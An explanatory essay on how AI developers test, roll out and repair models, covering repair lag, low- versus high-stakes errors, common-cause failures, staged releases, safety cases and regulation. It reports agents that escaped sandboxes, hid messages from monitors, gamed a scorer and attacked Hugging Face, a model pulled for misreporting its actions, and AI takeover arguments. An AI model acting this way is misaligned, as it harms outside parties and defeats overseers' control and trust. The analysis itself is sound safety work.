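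Testing on new variations is more informative. The developer could freeze the repaired version, then generate 300 new scenes with lorries of different colours, positions and lighting. If the car handles them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such scenes. This result covers only variations the scene generator can produce. Incidents can also continue after a company removes the cause it identified, as they did after Waymo's school bus fix.

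### Reusing the same tests

Even a good set of tests becomes less useful with each new version of the model. A developer who tries many changes and keeps those that pass gradually selects changes that suit the questions in the test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of a version that would get a perfect score because it answers every stored question correctly, even though it answers everything else wrongly.

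Using new questions for each version solves only part of the problem. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer proposes 50 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Sun and colleagues therefore make the test stricter with each proposal. They fix a total risk of ever approving a bad version, here 0.5%, and divide most of it among the proposals in proportion to 1/r², where r is the proposal's number. The first proposal gets about 0.24% and the tenth about 0.0024%. The shares never add up to more than the total risk, however many versions follow. The number of trials a good version needs grows slowly, with the logarithm of r.

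The researchers tried this on two AI analysts, agents that use a language model to plan a statistical analysis and then make a decision. One decided whether a new version of a medicine delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as the original. The other decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. Each was allowed to approve at most 5% of the medicines or features it should have rejected. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change to the analyst in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each method of checking the changes.

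With no checks, the medicine analyst exceeded the 5% limit in all 20 runs, and its error rate reached 9.8%. Accepting only changes that made the analyst better at recognising equivalent medicines did not help, because an analyst can approve more good medicines by approving more of everything. When versions were tested on a fixed set of simulated studies, some that were over the limit passed in 20% of runs. With newly simulated studies and the stricter rule for later proposals, no version exceeded the limit, but the final analysts recognised only 82% as many equivalent medicines as those chosen by a checker that knew the true error rates.

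The fixed set failed because it did not include the situations in which the changes caused harm. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added randomly drawn situations to their method, which had previously simulated studies with 24, 36 or 48 participants. This version rejected twelve changes that would have raised the error rate at other sizes, such as 30 or 42 participants. Four of the twelve did not affect the results at the original three sizes, so more testing at those sizes could not have revealed the problem.

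For the online shop, the fixed set caught all six harmful changes because they happened to cause errors in situations it covered. Fixed tests can therefore work well, but a developer can't tell from a pass whether the tests covered the right situations.

These analysts are much easier to test than a chatbot. The researchers could simulate thousands of studies with known answers, and because ordinary code made the final decision, they could test most changes without running a language model. Their guarantee covers only the situations they simulated. It also assumes that the analyst can't tell a simulated study from a real one, which may not be true of language models that recognise tests.

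### Changes that customers make

When the developer changes a model, it can at least test each version before anyone uses it. But customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. This produces weights that the developer has never tested. If a million customers do this and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of weakening some safeguard, about 1,000 of them will be using a weakened model, even though the original still passes every test.

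Persistent memory changes what the model reads before it answers, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose an assistant has recorded that its user is a pharmacist, and months later the user's teenage son uses the same account to ask about doses. The assistant may give him an answer it would not give a stranger. A test with an empty memory would miss this, and a developer can't test every possible memory. Each user's assistant gradually becomes a slightly different system, like the household robots that each learned in their own home.

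Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping an analyst's memory frozen while a version is in use. What it learns from its studies can go into the next version, which has to pass validation first. The analyst improves more slowly, but the test results still apply.

A customer may also prefer to keep an old version. When Sun and colleagues test an analyst by running it in full, they require it to use a fixed snapshot of its language model. They cite an earlier study, with a permitted error rate of 10%, in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised one agent's estimated error rate from 8% to 78%.

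Pinning a version in this way keeps the old test results valid but leaves the old faults in place. In the earlier example of 100 million agents that each meet an error once in 10 million days, the fleet met it about 141 times before the fix. If 2% of the agents stay on the old version, they will meet it another 73 times a year, so in less than two years they will have met it as often as the whole fleet did before the fix. The developer can end this by withdrawing the old version, but customers then have to test their own products again.

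Sun and colleagues offer a partial solution. If ordinary software limits an agent to a fixed list of analyses, researchers can calculate the error rate for an agent that approves a medicine whenever any analysis on the list would. No language model confined to the list can have a higher error rate, so the customer can change models without repeating the test. This requires someone to write the list, which is realistic for a statistical procedure but not for open-ended conversation.

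### Downloaded weights and local learning

A developer can withdraw an old version of a model only if it runs on the developer's servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, people can keep their own copies, fine-tune them, remove any filters and ignore later releases. The developer may not hear about errors in those copies and can't repair them, so the repair lag lasts for as long as people use them. In 2026, Sheng and Lu could still run Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023 and replaced in April 2024.

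Downloaded weights have an advantage for testing because their owner knows that nobody will change them unexpectedly. A careful test therefore remains valid as long as they are used in the same way.

The systems described here suggest that developers still control most changes to the weights in 2026. Even Cursor tests one shared model before each release, and Dwarkesh Patel considers learning on the job an unsolved problem. Memory is more widespread. ChatGPT, for example, has been able to remember details between conversations since 2024. These examples don't show how many copies users have fine-tuned or how much memory has changed the models' behaviour, and a developer that sees only its own version can't easily find out.

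## Which errors cannot be left to a later update?

A later update is enough only if the first occurrence of an error is tolerable, somebody notices it and the developer can still correct it. If an assistant emails a patient's records to a stranger, the developer can prevent a repeat but can't undo the disclosure. A believable wrong figure may go unnoticed for years. Developers also can't ensure that errors in downloaded models are corrected, because users don't have to install updates.

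### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

When each mistake does little harm, the developer doesn't have to foresee the difficult cases. If the world changes, the system behaves badly until the developer trains it on the new cases, and the total harm in the meantime is small.

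Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make is ρ. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always acted as intended, the total loss should be no more than about

ρk√T

up to a constant factor. If the system makes 100 times as many decisions, this allowance grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Researchers can prove such a bound for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano expects something similar to hold.

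The bound is useful only if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Because k is the number of decisions made before retraining, it grows with both the size of the fleet and the repair lag. A fleet that makes a million decisions a day and takes 14 days to repair has a k of 14 million. If a decision can lose at most $1, ρk is $14 million. For a fleet a hundred times as large, it is $1.4 billion. If the losses fall on something that doesn't grow with the fleet, such as one country's payment system, enlarging the fleet can turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one, even if the model stays the same.

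Low stakes do not guarantee safety, because, as Christiano warns, things could also go wrong in a thousand small steps that people don't understand. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that people want powerful AI to do things they can't do themselves, so they may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one. Retraining doesn't help if nobody can identify the mistakes.

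Christiano's other category is catastrophes, which he defines in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) as events that people are unwilling to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He counts only terrible decisions in situations that the system should have been able to handle, so a bridge collapsing under the car would not count.

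He proposed letting the catastrophes happen in invented situations. Before each real task, a second AI system, the adversary, invents situations meant to provoke a catastrophic action, and a judge examines the result. If the adversary succeeds, the developer trains the first system on that case and starts again. The real task begins only after the adversary has failed N times in a row.

The method depends on an adversary that can create situations at least as varied as those the system will meet in the real world. The judge also has to recognise a catastrophe, and Christiano noted that a powerful system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a person. He did not think the method could work on its own.

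### What one occurrence costs

In the earlier example of a million agents, an error occurred 2.4 times on average if the repair took two weeks, 1.1 times if it took a day and once if it was instant. Multiplying these counts by some invented costs gives:

| Error | Cost each time | Two-week repair | One-day repair | Instant repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 10 cents | 24 cents | 11 cents | 10 cents |
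| Fatal crash | $10 million | $24 million | $11 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1 trillion |

An instant repair removes more than half of the expected cost in every row, but it still leaves a negligible 10 cents for the typo and a trillion dollars for the catastrophe. Only measures taken before the catastrophe first occurs can reduce that trillion dollars.

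Suppose another test before release would cost $1 million and have a one-in-ten chance of finding the error. If repairing the error after release takes two weeks, the test would save an average of 2.4 cents on the typo, $2.4 million on the crash and $240 billion on the catastrophe. If the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the error exists, the average saving falls to $24,000 for the crash, which is less than the test costs, and to $2.4 billion for the catastrophe, which is still 2,400 times the cost.

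The same reasoning applies to errors that the fleet will probably never make. If the fleet performs a billion tasks a year, an error that occurs once in a hundred billion tasks has about a 1% chance of occurring in a given year. If that error would cost a trillion dollars, the expected loss is $10 billion a year.

Drexler's 1/N bound is not reassuring here either. It divides one occurrence among N agents, which makes sense if the harm stays with the agent that made the mistake. But if one agent's mistake starts an epidemic, it endangers all the other owners and people who have no agent. A larger fleet then increases the risk, because the first occurrence comes sooner.

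### When every copy fails at once

An error can also affect many copies the first time it occurs. In two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 cars, each car breaks down on one day in 1,000. In the first fleet, the breakdowns are independent, so about one car stops each day, and ten or more stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years. In the second, the cars share a flaw, and all 1,000 stop on the same day once in 1,000 days. Both fleets average one breakdown a day, and testing a single car would give the same failure rate for both. But the developer of the first fleet can learn from one stopped car and repair the others, whereas in the second fleet every car has stopped before the developer can repair any of them.

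Shared flaws also weaken backups. If three independent systems each miss a hazard once in 1,000 times, all three will miss it together once in a billion times. Three copies of one model that receive the same picture and respond in the same way will all miss it once in 1,000 times.

A mild common-cause failure occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights in much of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

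The software did have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a statement that appears in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent its choice to Waymo's remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

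Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, and a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 cars normally ask for help once every ten hours each, and ten employees each take a minute to answer a request (these figures are invented). Fewer than two requests arrive each minute, and the staff can answer ten. If all 1,000 cars ask at about the same time, the last one waits about 100 minutes.

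Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

In response to the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It announced a software update three days after the power cut, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). This was a reasonable response to a failure that mainly caused a traffic jam. But an earthquake could knock out the same traffic lights when fire engines need the streets. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie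 Mellon University, argues that because the cars responded wrongly to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that they could handle an earthquake.

Different language models can share flaws too, if their developers use the same safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how several influential techniques can fail. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, on the assumption that the raters consistently reward harmless behaviour. If raters everywhere like flattery, two companies that use this technique may both produce models that flatter, and neither model would be much use for checking the other.

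### Errors repeated on purpose

An attacker can make a rare error frequent, without changing the model, by repeatedly sending the query that triggers it. Suppose a model always fails on a phrase that appears in one ordinary message in ten billion. A fleet that handles a billion messages a day would receive it about once every ten days. Someone who knows the phrase could send it every second, or 86,400 times a day. Even if the error were repaired in 16 hours, the time Sangfor's system takes to repair a filter, the attacker could make 57,600 attempts first.

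Attackers can also produce common-cause failures on demand. If a million assistants read their users' email and share a weakness to a certain sentence, one person can send that sentence to all of them in a morning. The developer may not get the usual early warning from a first victim, because an attacker who finds such a weakness has no reason to report it and a strong reason to save it until it can do the most damage.

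How often an error has occurred by accident is a poor guide to how urgently it needs repair, because somebody could trigger it deliberately. The developer can wait for an attack before responding if the consequence is a rude answer. But when the model can transfer money or control machinery, the developer has to assume that somebody will look for the error and use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

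According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, AI agents it was testing in July escaped onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release, could find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

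OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

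Because the agents could share what they found, a rare discovery became common. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. After another agent reproduced the trick and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and used it. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it. A message board lets all 1,200 learn about the flaw, instead of only the one or two who found it. Drexler's fleet also shares lessons, but only after a developer has tested them in a new version, whereas here the trick spread directly from copy to copy.

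The agents also made similar choices. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Many also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions. The messages explain some of this agreement, but not all. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the machine that ran their sandbox.

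The 90% figure does not apply to all copies of the two models. Most of the tens of thousands of copies never used the board, and those that did had often been given impossible tasks and had already looked for a way to cheat. The figure still suggests that a developer shouldn't count on other copies to refuse once a few have started something.

OpenAI's chronology shows how long the warning signs went on:

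| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over the package service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
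| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its part in it, and Hugging Face discovered the attack first. OpenAI had 73 days of warning signs, counting from 8 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others.

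In between, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weak points that agents had used in the package service and removed a password they had shared. On 8 July, the agents began leaving their messages in folder names instead of files, and the next day one agent got out through a different flaw. The repair had not changed the models, and the research model had gone through training while the first message board was in use. The incident responders did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

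Once OpenAI had made the connection, it blocked the test completely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it paused all training and use of the model involved and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version it had overlooked. A developer with central control can evidently stop copies of its model, but it may need more than a week to find them all.

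OpenAI called the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and pointed out that its products have safeguards that the test lacked. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. This is good news for customers, but if each agent became 100 times less likely to attack and the number of agents grew 100 times, the expected number of attacks would stay the same.

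Testing can itself put people at risk, but Drexler's division of labour assumes that a developer can test a model before anyone is at risk from it. Running tens of thousands of agents already exposes people to risk, and to measure the agents' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would have protected other people's computers.

### A first try with no second

Hugging Face survived, and both companies could learn from the incident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody would survive to learn from a failure of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a system could kill everyone and its aims were slightly wrong, nobody would be left to correct them, so the developer would have to get them right on the "first critical try."

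Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares this to launching a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, helped by corrections sent from Earth, when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake, and no repair crew could reach it.

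Yudkowsky accepts that developers will learn something from practising on weaker systems, but he doubts that it will be enough. He argues that any experiment people can survive involves an AI that can't kill them, and an AI that reasons well will know that it can't. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The evaluation awareness of present models is a mild example of the same difficulty. Tests can also miss a fault because they don't match real conditions, even when nothing is trying to deceive anyone. NASA lost its Mars Observer after 11 months in space, probably because fuel vapour had slowly leaked into the pipes in zero gravity, which no test on Earth would have reproduced exactly.

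In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years to work on them. But he complained that people will have to rely on their first ideas, which turn out to be wrong in most fields.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes whether a try is critical from how likely it is to fail. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water might be poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after learning enough from similar, less dangerous projects.

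He also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. There is one if a single AI system could take over the world, and he thinks people should try to make sure none ever can, by keeping everyone else strong enough to stop it. This is harder if the defenders are also AI systems, because they might join the attacker. Even without an agreement, many systems could seek power at around the same time, for example during a war. If they did so months apart, people would have time to deal with one before the next, as long as the repair lag was shorter than the gap between failures.

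Others expect developers to learn more from practice. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay quotes earlier replies to him by Christiano and Sam Marks. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error. Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them.

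Drexler's 2019 proposal is instead to avoid building the one powerful agent that Yudkowsky fears. If every system does a bounded task with bounded resources, no single mistake can do unlimited damage, and Christiano's ρ stays small. The July incident casts some doubt on this view. Each agent had one task and its own sandbox, yet hundreds of them worked together and did things that one agent probably could not have done. Drexler could answer that the boundaries were poor, since the agents could all reach the same package service. His proposal then depends on boundaries that the systems inside them cannot get around, and people would have to get those right before the systems became dangerous.

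Yudkowsky and his critics agree that nobody can repair an error that kills everyone, and that people can learn from smaller failures. Several commenters on his essay concluded that the real disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of much stronger ones. Another described it as a question of speed, since a system stays under control if people can correct it faster than it goes off course.

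The events of 2026 give each side some support. The agents' bad behaviour appeared two months before it did serious harm, and they often wrote down their plans openly. This is the sort of early, clumsy failure that Marks hoped for. But OpenAI did not act on it in time, and its first repair lasted two days. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

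## What should be tested before release, during rollout and afterwards?

The evidence a developer needs about an error should depend on how often the error occurs, how much harm one occurrence does and whether anyone can undo that harm. OpenAI once used a similar test to choose which risks to prepare for in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, but the last criterion is still a good way to identify errors that developers can't leave to be repaired after release.

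Nobody can classify an error before knowing that it exists. A developer therefore has to start from outcomes, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and ask what evidence would justify a release:

| How often | Harm each time | Can anyone undo it? | Example | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Slight | Yes | An assistant writes dates in the wrong format | Representative tests showing a tolerable rate |
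| Routine | Severe | Yes or no | A car fails to give way at one unlit crossing in 200 | Representative tests, with no release until a repaired version passes |
| Rare | Slight | Yes | A car takes a needless detour | Working monitoring and a tested way to roll back |
| Rare | Severe | Yes | An agent deletes a database that has a backup | A rehearsal in which staff restore the backup in time |
| Rare | Severe | No | A car hits somebody at motorway speed | A tail estimate, and a barrier that does not depend on the model |
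| Too rare for the fleet to meet by accident | Catastrophic | No | An agent helps somebody start an epidemic | Several independent barriers, or no release |

Customers can move an error from one row to another. For example, if a company stops backing up its database, a mistaken deletion becomes irreversible even though the model has not changed.

Holding back a release is easiest when the error is routine. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying this was because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Tests had shown both regressions. For the error in the last row of the table, a developer would have to hold back a model that had never made the error, because nobody could show that it wouldn't.

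### When no test is long enough

If a fleet handles a billion tasks a day and its developer will accept one severe failure a year, the failure rate has to be below one in 365 billion. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a severe failure, or three years of the whole fleet's work. Tail estimation can't show it either, because published tests only reach rates of about one in a billion, and only for small models.

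A barrier outside the model can block the harmful result whatever the model does. A bank can refuse any transfer above a fixed sum, for example. If the model attempts something dangerous with probability p, and two barriers each miss a fraction m of such attempts, the rate of actual harm is

p × m × m

If each of the two barriers misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the rate at which the model attempts such actions, p, only has to be below one in 365,000. Showing this takes about 1.1 million trials without a dangerous attempt, and testing each barrier takes another 3,000 without a miss. The barriers are easier to test because testers can present dangerous actions to them directly instead of waiting for the model to attempt one. If each of these three results has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as about 85%, so a careful developer would test each part for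 longer.

The multiplication gives the wrong answer if the barriers share a weakness, as two filters built from the same language model may. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got through a barrier that OpenAI had expected to hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the attack that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has its strongest models continually try to break out of them.

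Other organisations control some of the most useful barriers. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for a California bill that would require companies selling made-to-order DNA to follow federal screening standards. This screening would also work against someone using downloaded weights, which no developer can update.

### A staged release at a billion uses a day

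Before release, the developer has roughly the evidence that a million trials can provide. The first stage of the rollout then runs the new version on 1% of traffic for a day, which is 10 million uses if the system gets a billion a day. An error that occurs once in a million uses should appear about ten times. An error that occurs once in 100 million uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing at this stage, yet after full release it will occur about ten times a day.

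| Stage | Exposures | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million error | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100-million error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 1% of traffic for a day | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10% for a day | 100 million | 3 in 100 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| All traffic for a day | 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

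A developer with more customers gets a lower limit per use, but not a lower limit on failures per day. If a share f of the traffic goes a day without a failure, and M is the fleet's daily use, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/(fM). Multiplying by M gives the number of failures a day after full release:

3/f

If the new version runs at 1% for a day without failures, it could still cause 300 failures a day once fully released, whether the fleet handles a million or a billion uses a day. A week without failures at 1% lowers this to about 43.

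The larger the next rollout step, the more unexpected failures it can produce. If a stage has no failures and the next has r times the exposure, the next stage could still have up to 3r failures, which is 30 for a tenfold step and six for a doubling. Going from 1% of users to everyone takes two tenfold steps or seven doublings. Doubling takes five more days, so it makes sense when each failure is serious but tolerable. If even one failure is intolerable, a slower schedule doesn't solve the problem, because the first 1% are real users too.

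These figures assume that the 1% is a random sample. Volunteers who like trying new software may never ask the questions that confuse it, and updating a fleet of cars first in Phoenix won't show how the new version handles snow. The figures also assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one in 1,000 failures, the limit after the first day rises to 3 in 10,000.

Some errors don't appear at the 1% stage, however carefully the developer looks. When San Francisco lost power, Waymo's cars sent so many requests at once that the remote staff fell behind. In the earlier example with 1,000 cars and ten employees, a new version running in ten cars would produce at most ten requests at a time, and the staff would answer them within a minute. To find this fault, the developer has to simulate the whole fleet sending requests at once. Other errors are noticed only after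 the stage has ended, such as an incorrect figure that nobody spots until the end of the tax year.

### When to halt a rollout

During the first stage, the old version still handles the other 99% of traffic, so the developer can compare the two on the same day and under the same conditions. If the old version makes a minor error once in a million uses, an equally reliable new version should make about ten such errors during its day at 1%, but chance alone could easily produce seven or 13.

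If the developer halts at 19 errors, an unchanged version has a 0.7% chance of being halted. A version that makes the error twice as often has a 62% chance, and one that makes it three times as often has a 99% chance. Halting at 14 would catch a doubling 93% of the time, but it would also stop an unchanged version 14% of the time. With 100 independent kinds of error and a limit of 19 for each, there is about an even chance that at least one will halt an unchanged version.

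The developer can pause the rollout at 14 errors while engineers look at the cases, and roll back at 19. Pausing does little harm if the alarm is false.

One confirmed occurrence of a severe error should be enough to trigger a rollback, even before anyone knows the cause. When the new version serves 1% of traffic, an error that occurs once in a million uses appears about every 2.4 hours. If the rollback takes six hours, users will meet the error another 2.5 times on average. After full release, they would meet it about 250 more times in the same six hours.

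For a rollback to be possible, the old version must still be able to run, and somebody on duty must have the authority to restore it. *Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early argument for preparing such contingency plans in case the precautions taken before release prove inadequate. Restoring the old version won't help if it has the same error, so the plan must also include ways to restrict what the system may do.

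### A safety case that changes with the evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It supports an overall claim with smaller claims, and each of those with evidence. Context matters because a car may be safe enough for dry city streets but not for flooded ones.

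For driverless taxis near school buses, the overall claim might be that the cars endanger children less than human drivers do. One supporting claim could be that the software fails to wait in fewer than 1% of varied encounters, with 300 failure-free simulations as evidence. Another could be that remote staff won't tell a waiting car to pass. Supporting that second claim would have required testing the staff as well as the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus because a staff member gave it a wrong answer.

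A developer can write such a document once, get approval and never open it again. To keep it useful, the developer has to state in advance what would prove each supporting claim wrong, then check the claims against what happens in use. If a claim fails, the developer restricts the system until new evidence supports the claim or a different argument replaces it.

Repair lag is one of the figures to track. In the earlier fleet of a million agents, a safety case that assumes a 14-day repair allows for 2.4 occurrences of the example error. If repairs actually take 56 days, as Waymo's school bus fix did, the number rises to 6.6. The lag should be measured from the earliest occurrence found in the records, because measuring from the first complaint would reward a company for hearing about problems late.

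The developer should also track how often a repaired error recurs per unit of exposure. Before making the repair, it has to define the error by the harm it causes, so that the same error with a new arrangement of cones doesn't count as a new problem.

Regressions per update show whether the repair process is safe. Suppose a developer assumes in the safety case that 1% of updates push a failure rate above its limit, but three of the last 50 did. If the assumption were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 1.4%. At the observed rate of 6%, a developer who began 95% sure that the model met the limit should be only about 51% sure after ten updates without new tests, instead of the 86% implied by the assumed rate.

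All three figures improve if the developer stops looking for errors, so they mean little without a record of how many cases its staff checked and how many errors outsiders found first.

### Rules for medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its predetermined change control plans address the problem that each improvement to learning software might need a new application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control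 Plans* (2024).

For instance, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds 95% of strokes in a fresh set of scans (the figure is invented). It couldn't use that plan to start diagnosing tumours. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers which changes still require a new submission. This arrangement suits repairs because, although a manufacturer can't predict which rare error will turn up, it can plan to retrain the program on missed strokes and set in advance the test that the new version must pass.

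The rules for driverless cars rely more on the manufacturer's own argument that the system is safe. In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management for the whole life of the system, monitor its performance on the road and record safety data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposals, says the manufacturer must document a safety case, supported by tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

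No affordable road test can compare death rates, so asking for several kinds of evidence is sensible, though it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that countries can differ in who certifies a car. UN Regulation No. 185 requires an authority to approve each type of car, and other participating countries recognise the approval. The parallel global technical regulation also lets a country allow manufacturers to certify their own cars.

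An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing software updates, and to contact the approval authority again if an update affects something it had approved. It is less settled how this will work for cars that learn from a fleet. A list of further work on the new rules, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to May 2026, still included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring.

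American vehicle law mostly deals with defects after release, through recalls. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards and don't need permission to install an update. Waymo could therefore return its cars to freeways without an outside test of the repair.

### Rules for AI systems in general

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these duties include quality management, monitoring, record-keeping and incident reporting. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments finalised in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

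The same amendments gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will also receive reports of serious incidents. When several products share one model, a single regulator is more likely to notice that their failures have a common cause.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to repeat their assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, much as in an FDA plan. High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 can avoid the requirements until somebody substantially modifies them, except for those that public authorities use after 2030. Agent Liability EU quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who called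 this treatment of existing systems "a loophole". It could give a company a reason to avoid a major update, even one that would remove dangerous faults.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Changes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The FDA reviews the plan with the device | Labelling and quality-system duties | Planned changes need no new application | Final guidance from December 2024, with a new version in August 2025 |
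| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment against the Act's requirements | Monitoring and incident reports | New assessment after a substantial modification | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
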